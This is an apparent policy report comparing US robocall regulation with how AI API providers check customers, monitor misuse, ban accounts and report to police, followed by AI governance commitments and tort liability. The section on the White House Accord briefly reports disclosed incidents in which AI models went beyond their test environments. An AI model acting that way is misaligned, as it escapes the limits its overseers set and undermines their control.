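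Robocall numbers improved in 2026. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) counts 48.7 billion robocalls in the previous 12 months, the lowest total for any such period since November 2022. Telemarketing and suspected scam calls came to 2.13 billion in July, about the 2024 monthly average, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026). News 12 reported in April 2026 that people were getting more robocalls than ever, which appears to conflict with YouMail's totals.

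The FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database in August 2025, and robocalls reached a multi-year low that October. The timing suggests the removals may have helped, but monthly volume had risen about 15% from that low by July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes this as a common pattern. Calls fall when regulators stop a major scam or introduce a new countermeasure, then often recover as callers find a way around it, for example by using new numbers.

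### Complaints fell faster than calls

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints about unwanted calls through the National Do Not Call Registry. The table combines figures from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) with spoofing complaints from the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). The FTC figures cover years ending September 30, while the FCC figures cover calendar years and stop at 2024.

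| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints to the FTC | 5.01m | 3.05m | 2.12m | 2.09m | 2.62m |
| FTC complaints about robocalls | 3.43m | 1.84m | 1.16m | 1.10m | 1.60m |
| FTC complaints about live callers | 1.10m | 0.89m | 0.73m | 0.76m | 0.80m |
| FCC complaints about spoofing | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 | |

Robocall complaints to the FTC fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024. Michigan's attorney general attributed her state's drop in complaints to action against companies that knowingly routed illegal calls (*AG Nessel's Efforts Result in Michigan Seeing Reduction in Robocall Complaints*, 2023). But YouMail's count of robocalls hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, so people were complaining much less per robocall. Some may have stopped bothering to complain, and others may have had an app that silenced the calls before they noticed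 them.

The FTC doesn't verify these complaints, and it warns that they are not a survey of consumers. Complaints were about 48% lower in 2025 than in 2021, but the FTC's announcement described this as a drop in "unwanted calls." Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) adds that robocall complaints remained well below their 2017 peak.

In 2025, robocall complaints to the FTC rose by 46%. YouMail's count of scam and telemarketing calls also rose, though by a different amount, so the increase in calls was probably real.

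Spoofing complaints fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024, which is the best sign in the complaint data that caller authentication helped. Spoofing was also the only one of the four complaint categories the FCC reports that fell in 2024. But one complaint can appear in as many as three categories, and people can only complain about spoofing if they realise that the number was false.

### Victims kept losing money

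Reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose by 16% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. Victims who lost money lost an average of $3,690. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), citing the Detroit Free Press, puts the average at $3,973 for the first half of 2026.

Loss totals vary with what they include. The Congressional Research Service reports more than $3.5 billion in 2025 losses to imposter scams, in which the criminal pretends to be a bank, an official or someone else the victim trusts. These scams can arrive by phone, text, email or other means. The New Hampshire figure, nearly $2 billion, covers only robocalls and texts. Both figures depend on victims reporting their losses, and a few very large losses can move an average.

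Losses can also rise while calls fall. A scammer who buys a list of a bank's customers may make a thousand calls and steal more than one who dials a million numbers at random. Most of the carriers' duties deal with call volume, including the KYUP rule, under which a thousand well-chosen calls would hardly count.

### The end of the car-warranty calls

Regulators have had clearer success against single campaigns. The best known offered recipients extended car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC ordered US carriers to stop carrying calls from the group behind billions of these calls, which included the company Sumco Panama. The agency later said the calls had fallen by 99%. By 2025, warranty calls ranked only sixth among complaint topics at the FTC, far behind calls about reducing debt.

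The blocking order, rather than the FCC's fine of almost $300 million, reduced the illegal calls, since the fine came a year later, in August 2023. The FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department that September, and neither agency had collected any of it by the end of 2024.

The total number of robocalls still stayed within its usual range. Other callers, or the same people selling something else, evidently made up the difference, so the number of warranty calls that stopped is a poor estimate of how many illegal calls the order prevented. Cutting off a campaign does help the people it would have cheated, and a scam costs more to run when it has to start again with a new script and new phone companies.

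### What would have happened without the duties?

All these figures compare one period with another, so they can't separate the effect of the TRACED Act or STIR/SHAKEN from everything else that changed, including the blocking tools that phone makers, carriers and app developers offered. Illegal calls might have doubled without the duties, in which case a flat total would be a considerable achievement, or the duties might have made little difference.

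The FCC phased in caller authentication, so a researcher could test whether it reduced illegal calls by comparing the number from companies already covered with the number from companies not yet covered. The largest carriers had to adopt it by June 2021, small companies without their own networks a year later, and most other small ones by June 2023.

Even this comparison could be misleading. Suppose the Ohio scammer leaves a large carrier in July 2021 and places the same million calls through a small one that has no duty yet. The large carrier's count falls by a million and the small carrier's rises by a million, so the difference between them changes by two million, even though people in Ohio get as many calls as before. A sound study would have to follow callers as they moved between carriers, or measure calls where people receive them.

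### Where the calls went

Traces give some idea of how callers moved. In 2020, about half of the Industry Traceback Group's traces ended abroad. TransNexus reports that fewer than 10% did by 2025. The simplest explanation is that the duties on gateway providers made it harder for foreign phone companies to get illegal calls into the United States.

Unwanted calls rose in 2025, however, which suggests that those callers had not given up. Many probably found a way in through US companies instead. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC how this can work. An illegal caller sets up an originating provider in the United States, which places the call. When someone answers, a second internet call connects that person to a call centre overseas. A trace of the first call correctly ends at a US company, even though the caller is speaking from abroad.

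Some of the change may not be real, since companies report their own location. Most of the new companies that appear in traces list a U.S. location in the FCC's database, but the traceback group told the FCC that some companies claiming to be American appeared to be overseas.

Relocation to the US is partial progress even if the number of calls stays the same, because a real US company has staff whom police can question and perhaps assets that a court can seize. A false registration provides neither, and it avoids the extra scrutiny that gateway providers owe to foreign traffic. We can't tell from the trace data alone how much of the fall is due to success, relocation or false registration. Records of who controls these companies, and where they log in and pay from, would be better evidence. The FCC expects its proposed KYUP rules to expose companies with only nominal US operations, but that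 depends on carriers checking more than the address on the form.

Illegal callers changed their methods as well as their routes. Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) says they can no longer easily spoof numbers, so they often buy real ones and go through millions of them to stay ahead of spam filters. That would explain how spoofing complaints could fall while unwanted calls rose. Buying numbers also makes illegal calling somewhat more expensive and leaves a record of who supplied them. Phillips reported that the FCC voted in November 2026 to keep several Chinese companies from getting numbers directly, a measure aimed at that supply.

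Other scammers use text messages, which were the most common way imposter scams reached people in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The traceback group has also traced more live scam calls and SIM boxes, partly because it went looking for them. The FTC's complaint data give only weak support for a general shift to live callers. Among complaints that specified the type of call, the live share rose from 24% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. But the number of live-call complaints fell over those years, and their share rose because robocall complaints fell faster. By 2025, the live share was back down to 33%.

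### Lawful calls that carriers block or mislabel

About half of robocalls are neither telemarketing nor suspected scams. In July 2026 there were about 2.2 billion of these calls, including bank alerts and messages from doctors and schools. If carriers' software wrongly blocked or labelled as spam a hypothetical 1% of them, that would be 22 million calls in a month. Most would matter little, but a few might concern a hospital appointment or real fraud on someone's account. Callers labelled as spam usually learn only that nobody answered.

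The problems companies have described to the FCC mostly involve honest calls that don't fit the usual pattern. T-Mobile reported that some forwarded calls arrive without the proper technical information, so software wrongly blocks or labels them. For example, when a doctor forwards calls from an office line to a mobile phone, the record of the forwarded call may look odd even though the doctor is doing nothing suspicious.

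Relay services have a more serious problem. They let people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking use the phone, often through an operator who passes on what each person says. As Hamilton Relay explained to the FCC, one call comes in to the relay centre and a separate one goes out, and different carriers give the outgoing calls different caller ID grades. Relay companies say some carriers have begun to treat their calls as unsigned, or have threatened to, unless the relay companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Several say they can't, because they don't qualify as the kind of phone company that can get a signing token.

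These services are among the best-vetted callers in the country. The FCC certifies many of them, and users of some must register and prove they are eligible. Sorenson, a relay provider, wants carriers to give relay calls an A automatically. The FCC is considering this but has asked whether bad actors could exploit it. Bad actors would try to get their calls into any category that carriers must trust.

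Blocking an emergency call by mistake could do more harm. Carriers may not block emergency calls to 911, but the blocking rules don't mention 988, the national suicide and crisis line. The FCC has asked whether to extend the protection to 988, but worries that this could expose the line to more spoofed or malicious calls, which would take up counsellors' time.

Illegal calls that carriers fail to stop also hurt honest callers. WJR advises people not to answer calls from unknown numbers. This is sensible, but many who follow the advice will miss calls they want. If the duties reduced scam calls enough for people to start answering again, clinics and schools could gain more than they lose from the occasional call blocked by mistake. The call counts so far give little reason to expect that.

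### Small carriers and the price of compliance

Large carriers can spread the cost of new equipment and compliance staff over millions of customers. A TNS executive says in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus". TNS has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of services these carriers would need, but the point is plausible.

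Some companies need the cooperation of others in order to comply. Breezeline and Vyve Broadband told the FCC in 2024 that they had fully adopted STIR/SHAKEN, then in 2025 that they had not adopted it at all. Both said they did not control the network infrastructure they would need. Murray and colleagues suggest that the FCC's new $10,000 penalty for false filings may have prompted corrections like these. If so, the penalty made the database more accurate but did not protect any more customers.

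In 2023 the FCC decided against requiring every intermediate provider to sign unsigned calls, partly because of the cost. But in May 2026 it proposed a version of that duty for calls arriving from older networks, reasoning that many of these providers already have the equipment. In the same notice, the FCC also proposed base fines of $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to follow the KYUP rules, and $1,000 for each call with an improper grade. Carriers would also have to report other companies that they reasonably suspect of carrying illegal calls, so a small carrier would need people who can judge its business partners as well as its own customers.

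The FCC has long justified such costs by the size of the harm. When it first required caller authentication in 2020, it estimated the potential benefit of ending illegal robocalls at $13.5 billion a year, with about $3 billion from avoiding wasted time and nuisance and $10.5 billion from avoiding fraud. By that estimate, a rule that prevented even 1% of the harm would be worth $135 million a year, enough to cover a good deal of equipment and staff time.

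This reasoning is fair but incomplete, and it depends on the 1% being a real reduction. If a rule only moves calls from one carrier to another, the industry bears the cost and the public gains almost nothing. A large enough estimate of the harm can also make nearly any rule look worthwhile, including several rules that are each credited with preventing the same calls. A fuller account would subtract the cost of lawful calls that go unanswered because of blocking and labelling.

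### Making companies share the loss

US carriers that break the FCC's rules owe any fine to the government, and a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. Singapore has tried another approach for some kinds of fraud. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which the country's financial and communications regulators brought into force in December 2024, assigns a victim's loss in a fixed order:

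1. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending immediate alerts about outgoing payments, it bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company bears the loss.
3. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

The phone companies' duties are narrow. They must accept texts that display a sender's name only from authorised distributors, block such texts from anyone else, and filter texts for known malicious links. A company can therefore check whether it has complied, but a US carrier can't do the same with a duty to take "effective measures". A victim doesn't have to prove that the phone company knew about the scam.

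The framework also has narrow coverage. It applies only when someone follows a link to a fake website or app, enters account details there, and loses money in an unauthorised payment. It excludes victims who read out a password over the phone or knowingly send the money. The Ohio scammer's victims would get nothing. Even a large fall in the losses it covers would therefore be weak evidence that loss-sharing reduces scam calls.

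Australia chose broader duties and much larger penalties. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, is meant to apply first to banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The most serious breaches carry a maximum penalty of about A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of turnover during the breach, whichever is largest. Victims can seek compensation through an external complaints service or in court.

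The Australian law also addresses overblocking by giving a company a safe harbour of up to 28 days while it investigates a suspected scam. A customer generally can't sue over a service suspended in that period if the company acted in good faith and in proportion to the threat. But an honest business may not survive four weeks without its phone line. The duties apply only after the government designates an industry, so passing the law in 2025 did not by itself change what phone companies had to do.

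Like the FCC's fines, both schemes work best against companies that can pay. A bill before the US Congress, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, tries to address this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House version would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, which could lead their insurers to demand better precautions. The money would be set aside before any illegal calls were made, but honest new companies would also have to provide it, and insurers might charge small carriers the most because they know the least about them.

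## What do AI API providers already know and do about their customers?

No general US rule requires API providers to identify their customers the way FCC rules require phone companies to know their callers. The largest AI companies nevertheless check some customers' identities, scan requests for misuse, ban accounts and occasionally contact the police. How much they do voluntarily matters for Kraakman's second condition, because a legal duty adds little where a company already has enough reason to keep wrongdoers out.

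### Identity checks

Opening an ordinary API account takes little more than an email address and a way to pay. OpenAI asks for more when a customer wants certain models or features. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) dates this ID check to April 2025, when customers could use a government-issued ID to get access to OpenAI's advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation.

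OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says OpenAI may now require business verification, identity verification or both. A business should be ready to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, and to describe its activities or planned use of OpenAI. OpenAI may check the answers against official registers and screen the business for risk. Identity verification requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie.

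These are much the same details that the FCC wants phone companies to collect, but its proposal would cover every new or renewing customer. OpenAI mainly checks customers who want additional access, and those who aren't approved keep their existing access. A scammer who only wants scripts for phone calls can get them from an ordinary model, so may never have a reason to verify.

Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* limits them to "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users for ID when they open certain capabilities, or during its integrity and safety checks. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* overstated the policy by reporting that users would soon need an ID "in order to use the service". Anthropic has since added business verification, which requires an organisation's legal name,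 address and registration number, and an ID from the person acting for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper documents, so people without a physical photo ID can't pass their checks. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries", and OpenAI accepts them only from countries it supports. Someone who fails Anthropic's check several times can ask its staff to look at the case. OpenAI doesn't let staff override a result or give further details about it, though some customers can retry or appeal.

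Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, and says it will disclose them to others only in response to valid legal process. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them but does not give users a fixed period. By contrast, the FCC proposes that phone companies keep their records for four years after a customer leaves.

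Neither company checks its customers' users, so the Ohio scammer could use a verified customer's writing application without showing ID, much as Kramer reached Lingo through Life Corporation.

### Vetted access to riskier capabilities

For some models and features, OpenAI also requires a separate review or approval. Its August 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5 described a programme that gave vetted life-science organisations a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI introduced a similar scheme for cybersecurity work in February 2026. Anthropic has exempted some vetted users from the filters that block dangerous biology and chemistry answers.

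Vetting helps when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask about the same software weakness. Vetting also avoids one problem with caller ID grades, which is that carriers assign them but other companies have to rely on them. An AI company that vets a customer relies on its own judgement and is likely to get some of the blame if the customer misuses the model. It still earns money from every customer it approves, so it has some incentive to be lenient, though less than a carrier does.

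### From a flagged request to a ban

Most monitoring starts with a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possibly about weapons". OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation described a two-stage system. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a slower model checked whether the answer contained prohibited information, and the system could block the answer. Presumably the slower model would cost too much to run on every conversation.

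After blocking an answer, a provider still has to decide what to do about the account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled one ChatGPT account (O’Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and staff then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to tell the police. The two decisions have different standards, so OpenAI can ban someone without reporting them.

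OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the misuse they find. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described banning users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One wanted a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records, to give early warning of trips by people classed as "Uyghur-related and high-risk". Another asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government.

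The first user asked for help with the proposal, not with building the tool, so OpenAI couldn't confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used it. An AI company often sees the preparation for a harmful act but not the act itself.

These reports also don't show how common misuse is, because each company chooses which cases to publish and can only describe the ones it detected. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, much as a rise in phone traces may only reflect what the tracers were looking for.

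When a harmful request comes through someone else's application, banning the account would cut off all of the application's users. The GPT-5 documentation described a partial solution, a "safety identifier" that an application attaches to each request to distinguish one user from another. OpenAI could then respond to a single user without necessarily learning that person's name. OpenAI said it would recommend the identifier to applications that repeatedly sent harmful biology requests, and might cut off those that refused. The provider still has to rely on the application to assign identifiers honestly, as a phone carrier relies on a reseller's promise to check its callers.

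### Requests that the provider doesn't keep or the developer can't see

OpenAI's standard API terms have allowed it to keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some business customers instead get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider stores neither after responding. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this.

Under a zero-retention contract, a classifier can still check the text as it passes through. But reviewers can't go back to see whether a suspicious request was part of a pattern, and investigators can't recover the request later. If investigators asked a traceback-style question about a request made 20 days earlier, a provider with 30-day logs could answer it, but one with a zero-retention contract could probably say only which customer had used the service at that time.

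Amazon sells access to several developers' models through its cloud service, Bedrock. It has told customers that the developers can't see their requests, so any monitoring of customers is largely up to Amazon. Someone Anthropic has banned might therefore be able to use the same Claude model through Bedrock, unless the two companies share information about their customers.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

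In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI confirmed this. O'Leary wrote that reviewers in June 2025 had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before making a referral. Canadian politicians summoned the company's leaders to explain.

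The argument for warning the police is that OpenAI's own staff had reviewed the account and thought the user's conduct serious enough to ban it. The police might also have known other things about the user that would have made the conversations more alarming. We can't tell whether they would have acted or whether that would have prevented the shooting.

The arguments against a low threshold are privacy and the number of false alarms. To use invented figures, suppose that 500 of a company's 500 million users are planning violence, and that its software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 450 people who are planning violence and about 50,000 who are not, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be planning violence. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but they have to judge mostly from text, and novelists and people with violent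 thoughts they will never act on can also write alarming things.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact and to periodically review the thresholds in its detection software.

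O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible, with experts' help, several months before the letter, though Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the looser criteria as a new promise. The change therefore apparently came before the attack. If it did, OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rechecking old cases would have been a fairly easy precaution.

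The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Unlike a phone company acting on an FCC notice, OpenAI had no legal duty to keep the user from returning. It has promised to improve its detection.

This was a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI dealt with the user directly. If the attacker had used another company's chatbot built on OpenAI's API, the police would have had to ask that company who the user was.

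### What companies must tell the authorities and each other

US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it. The law doesn't require them to search for such material, so it resembles the FCC's 1992 "actual notice" test more than the newer duties on carriers. California also requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but that category is meant for catastrophic risks, not ordinary fraud.

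Where such rules don't apply, companies mostly decide for themselves when to report misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said it had banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

AI companies also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is much less than phone companies have to do. No AI company has to answer a competitor's question about where a harmful request came from, or refuse a customer because another company banned them.

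### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The US government has come closest to a general rule on customer checks with a proposal for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign persons with an interest in an account, keep records on those accounts, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* gives the purpose as preventing foreign attackers from using US cloud services against critical infrastructure or national security, including by training large AI models.

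Besides identity checks, the draft has sections on reporting the training of large AI models, assessing companies' compliance, and special measures against particular foreign countries or persons. The reseller section is especially relevant here because it would make the company that owns the equipment answerable for checks that another business carries out.

The proposal would not have covered most API customers, though. It concerns infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends text to a finished model and gets text back is not renting such infrastructure. A foreign group would have faced an identity check to train its own model on US computers, but not to use an existing model through an API.

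Public comments closed in April 2024. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and it does not appear to have issued one since. The other order, which Trump signed in January 2021, still supports the proposal's identity checks.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document new models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, have four more duties:

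1. evaluate the model, including by testing how it responds to attempts to misuse it
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
4. protect the model from theft and intrusion

The European Commission's power to fine companies under these provisions was due to start in August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

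None of these duties expressly requires a company to identify its customers. A July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives filtering requests and limiting API access to vetted users as examples of ways to reduce risk. A developer can choose other methods if they work. Like the FCC's 2020 rule requiring "effective measures", this approach leaves companies with some uncertainty about whether they have done enough.

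The FCC's rule depends on the amount of illegal traffic, even if each crime is small, whereas the EU's extra duties concern large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Thousands of small bank scams written with the same model might never count as a systemic risk. The EU duties also fall on whoever puts the model on the market, so a platform that only resells access would usually have none.

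### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text is short, at under 400 words according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to:

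1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the work

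The companies also agreed to keep their models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models went beyond their test environments. The Accord therefore concentrates on what models do. The first layer could include monitoring for dangerous requests, but the reported terms contain no duty to identify customers, check resellers or close the accounts of people who misuse a model.

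Trump expected government agencies to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and promised that "we are going to nab them." When these people operate from abroad, they may be as hard to catch as illegal callers.

Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although they attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Both companies run cloud platforms that sell access to other companies' models, so even a strict reading of the Accord would leave out two important API providers.

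The Accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

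The Accord has no penalties for companies that miss these dates, and Trump called it "morally binding". In October the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents of rogue model behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The signatories accepted in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed binding rules and liability for AI developers, but none of those bills is law.

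### Law, promises and company choice

The table separates legal duties from public promises and from the decisions that companies still make for themselves.

| | Required by law | Promised publicly | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | No general duty in the US or under the EU's model rules | OpenAI and Anthropic describe the documents they may request | Which customers to check, and when |
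| Watching for misuse | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Accord: controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks | Detection methods, thresholds and most decisions about keeping requests |
| Closing accounts | No general duty to ban a user for misuse | OpenAI: better detection of banned users who return | Grounds for a ban, and appeals |
| Telling the police | US: report known child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse | OpenAI: refer credible, imminent threats even without a stated target, means or time | Whether a particular conversation meets the threshold |
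| Reporting serious incidents | EU and California, for the largest models | | Most reports of ordinary misuse |
| Outside audits | EU: evaluate systemic-risk models, though the Act doesn't always require an outsider | Accord: hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | The audit's scope and completion date |
| Warning other providers | No general duty | Frontier Model Forum members: share information on threats | Whether to name a banned customer |

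## When is an AI provider legally liable for a user's misuse?

The US has no general federal statute on whether an AI provider must compensate the people its users harm. Victims therefore rely mainly on tort law, which is mostly state law that courts developed long before AI providers existed. Victims can argue that the provider was careless (negligence), sold a defective product (product liability), or knowingly helped the wrongdoer (aiding and abetting).

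### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and thereby caused their injury. Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ramakrishnan also thinks it is the best foundation for this area of law, though not sufficient alone.

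The Ohio scammer's victims would have trouble establishing duty, the first element of negligence. Negligence law covers foreseeable risks of physical injury, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, the consumer may have no negligence claim against anyone, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem". When a human scammer commits the fraud, the victim can sue the scammer, but the limit on claims for financial loss still applies to a suit against the provider. Negligence may therefore do little about phone scams, the kind of misuse for which Congress and the FCC wrote the telephone duties.

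Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would cover the fraudulent sales agent. It might also cover a model that writes scripts for a user who says they are for fraud, since a person who did so could be an accomplice. It would not cover the model if the scammer posed as a bank employee, because a person who wrote the scripts without knowing about the fraud would have done nothing wrong.

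Physical injury raises a different problem, because people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do, though courts make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Although an AI company is not a therapist and may have hundreds of millions of users, the comparison isn't far-fetched, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and banned it.

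A company can also be careless in choosing whom to supply, like someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Ramakrishnan lists careless "entrustments" of dangerous but non-defective models among the harms that negligence law can cover but more specialised rules may miss. Careless entrustment is the part of tort law closest to a "know your customer" duty.

Courts often explain the second element, lack of reasonable care, with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

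B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that checking the customers of a model with strong hacking abilities costs $200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 million attack from 2% to 1%. The check saves an average of $500,000 a year (1% of $50 million), which is more than it costs, so a provider that skipped it would be careless. Real cases are harder to judge because nobody knows the probabilities.

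The plaintiff must also prove causation. The Ohio scammer could have written the scripts without help, used a competitor's model, or run an open-weight model. The more ordinary the model's help was, the harder it is to show that the help made a difference.

A careless provider can still argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause, an independent act that breaks the link between the provider's carelessness and the injury. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime was one of the things that made the defendant's conduct careless. A provider that skips checks meant to keep out hackers would therefore struggle to argue that a hacker's crime was unforeseeable.

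A company's own safety work may help to prove that a crime was foreseeable. For instance, OpenAI's reports on misuse show that it knew what some users were attempting. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to find those risks. Prodigy faced a similar problem when screening its users' posts exposed it to liability. A developer can't count on ignorance as a defence, because a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have looked. Still, the disincentive to look is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

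### Product liability

A plaintiff in a product liability case doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless for some kinds of defect. But it is uncertain whether a model is a product, because according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

A federal judge in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The judge allowed the case to continue, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Ramakrishnan cites a report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the decision.

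Product liability fits cases where a chatbot harms its own user better than cases where a user misuses it to harm someone else. A model that writes a persuasive script for a scammer posing as a bank employee is working as designed. To argue that the model is defective, the victim would have to describe a safer design, such as one that refuses these requests, but that design would also refuse a real bank's requests for similar scripts.

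Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability focuses on the finished product and on consumers' interests, so it may distract a jury from the developer's procedures and from other people the product endangers. Checking customers and monitoring accounts are procedures, so a victim who thinks a provider did too little of either probably has a better claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability may not apply without an ordinary commercial sale, as when a thief steals a model or a developer uses one internally.

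Ramakrishnan would, however, borrow one rule from it. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take a negligence case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help victims when a chatbot had urged the user to attack them, but it would help less when the user had asked a series of innocent-looking questions.

### Aiding and abetting

A company that deliberately helps a criminal can share liability for the crime. Liability is harder to decide when a company offers the same service to everyone and knows that some customers abuse it. The Supreme Court has considered companies in roughly this position three times since 2023, and no justice has voted against the company.

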